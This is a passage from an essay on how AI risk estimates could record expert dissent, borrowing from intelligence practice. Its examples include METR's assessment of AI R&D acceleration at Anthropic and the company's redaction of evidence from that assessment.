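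The next difficulty is deciding who speaks for an organization. Intelligence agencies dissent as institutions, but people who work on AI often publish their own views. METR gave a good example of a partial dissent in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal comment reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). She wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. An estimate should print one position for each organization and label personal views as personal, so that METR doesn't seem to have two votes.

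No one has the authority over an AI risk estimate that the Director of National Intelligence has over an intelligence estimate. Even the chair of the International AI Safety Report has no authority over the companies and governments that contribute. A national government could appoint an official to issue its own AI estimates. That official would need protection from being fired over an unwelcome judgment, as the 2025 firing of the National Intelligence Council's acting chair shows. A qualified candidate would probably have already taken a public position on AI risk. Whenever most of the listed bodies disagree with the official, the law could require the estimate to give the official's view and the main opposing view equal prominence, as Allen Dulles chose to do in 1956.

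### Evidence that companies own

Intelligence agencies also keep evidence from each other, as the CIA did with most of its reports on Iraq's aluminum tubes. But they all work for the same president, who can order them to share it, whereas an AI evaluator usually needs the company's permission to see its evidence.

Anthropic invited METR in and gave it what METR called "unprecedented access", but could still redact any information that was not public. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. The redactions included their analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's conclusion that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how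 it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since an assessment of a dangerous race shouldn't help developers move faster. Withholding the information is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered without reading the redacted passages.

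METR handled the problem about as well as it could. It had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. Unlike INR, which never had to worry that the CIA would exclude it, METR noted that it could lose access in the future if it criticized redactions.

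A government estimate could go further with two versions. Officials and the listed dissenters would read the full text under a duty of confidentiality, and the public would get a shorter one with the same dissents. Voluntary access to company evidence may not be enough for this. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least give the evidence to people the company did not choose.

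Secrecy also keeps outsiders from correcting mistakes. If the CIA had published the dimensions of Iraq's tubes, any engineer who knew the Italian Medusa rocket could have pointed out the resemblance. Most AI assessments are public, so outsiders with relevant knowledge can correct them. But their authors also write for investors, voters, competitors and possible recruits. For example, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings.

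### False balance, delay and publicity

A printed dissent can make a fringe view look as important as the consensus. If 38 of 40 experts support a judgment and the other two get half the page, a hurried reader may conclude that the field is split. The chair can reduce this risk by taking a clear position in the main text, keeping dissents short in the summary, and stating how many of the listed bodies joined each dissent. These steps don't help if the list itself is unbalanced. The risk of false balance is therefore mostly a reason to choose the list carefully, not to leave out dissents, which would create a false consensus.

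Officials who see experts disagree may decide to wait, as the officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey tended to do. Waiting could be harmful because models may improve a lot in the meantime. By METR's estimate, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had in the two years to October 2025. An official who expected the older pace and waited a year would instead face about two years' worth of progress at that pace. Dissenters should therefore say whether better evidence is likely to arrive, and when. If none is coming, the official will have to decide under uncertainty anyway and may as well do so now. Leaving out the dissent wouldn't prevent delay for long, because a company that opposed a new rule could publicize the disagreement.

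The third objection applies more to AI than to intelligence. A secret footnote brings its author little fame, but a public dissent could attract donations to a campaign group, customers to a company or readers to a professor, and some people would dissent for those reasons. An AI estimate could remove the weakest of these dissents, as Kent's drafting meetings did, by requiring dissenters to defend them in person before publication. Requiring a named premise and a dated indicator would also make empty dissents more embarrassing.

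Unlike the estimates of Kent's time, an AI estimate should also report how earlier dissents turned out, including those that proved the chair wrong.
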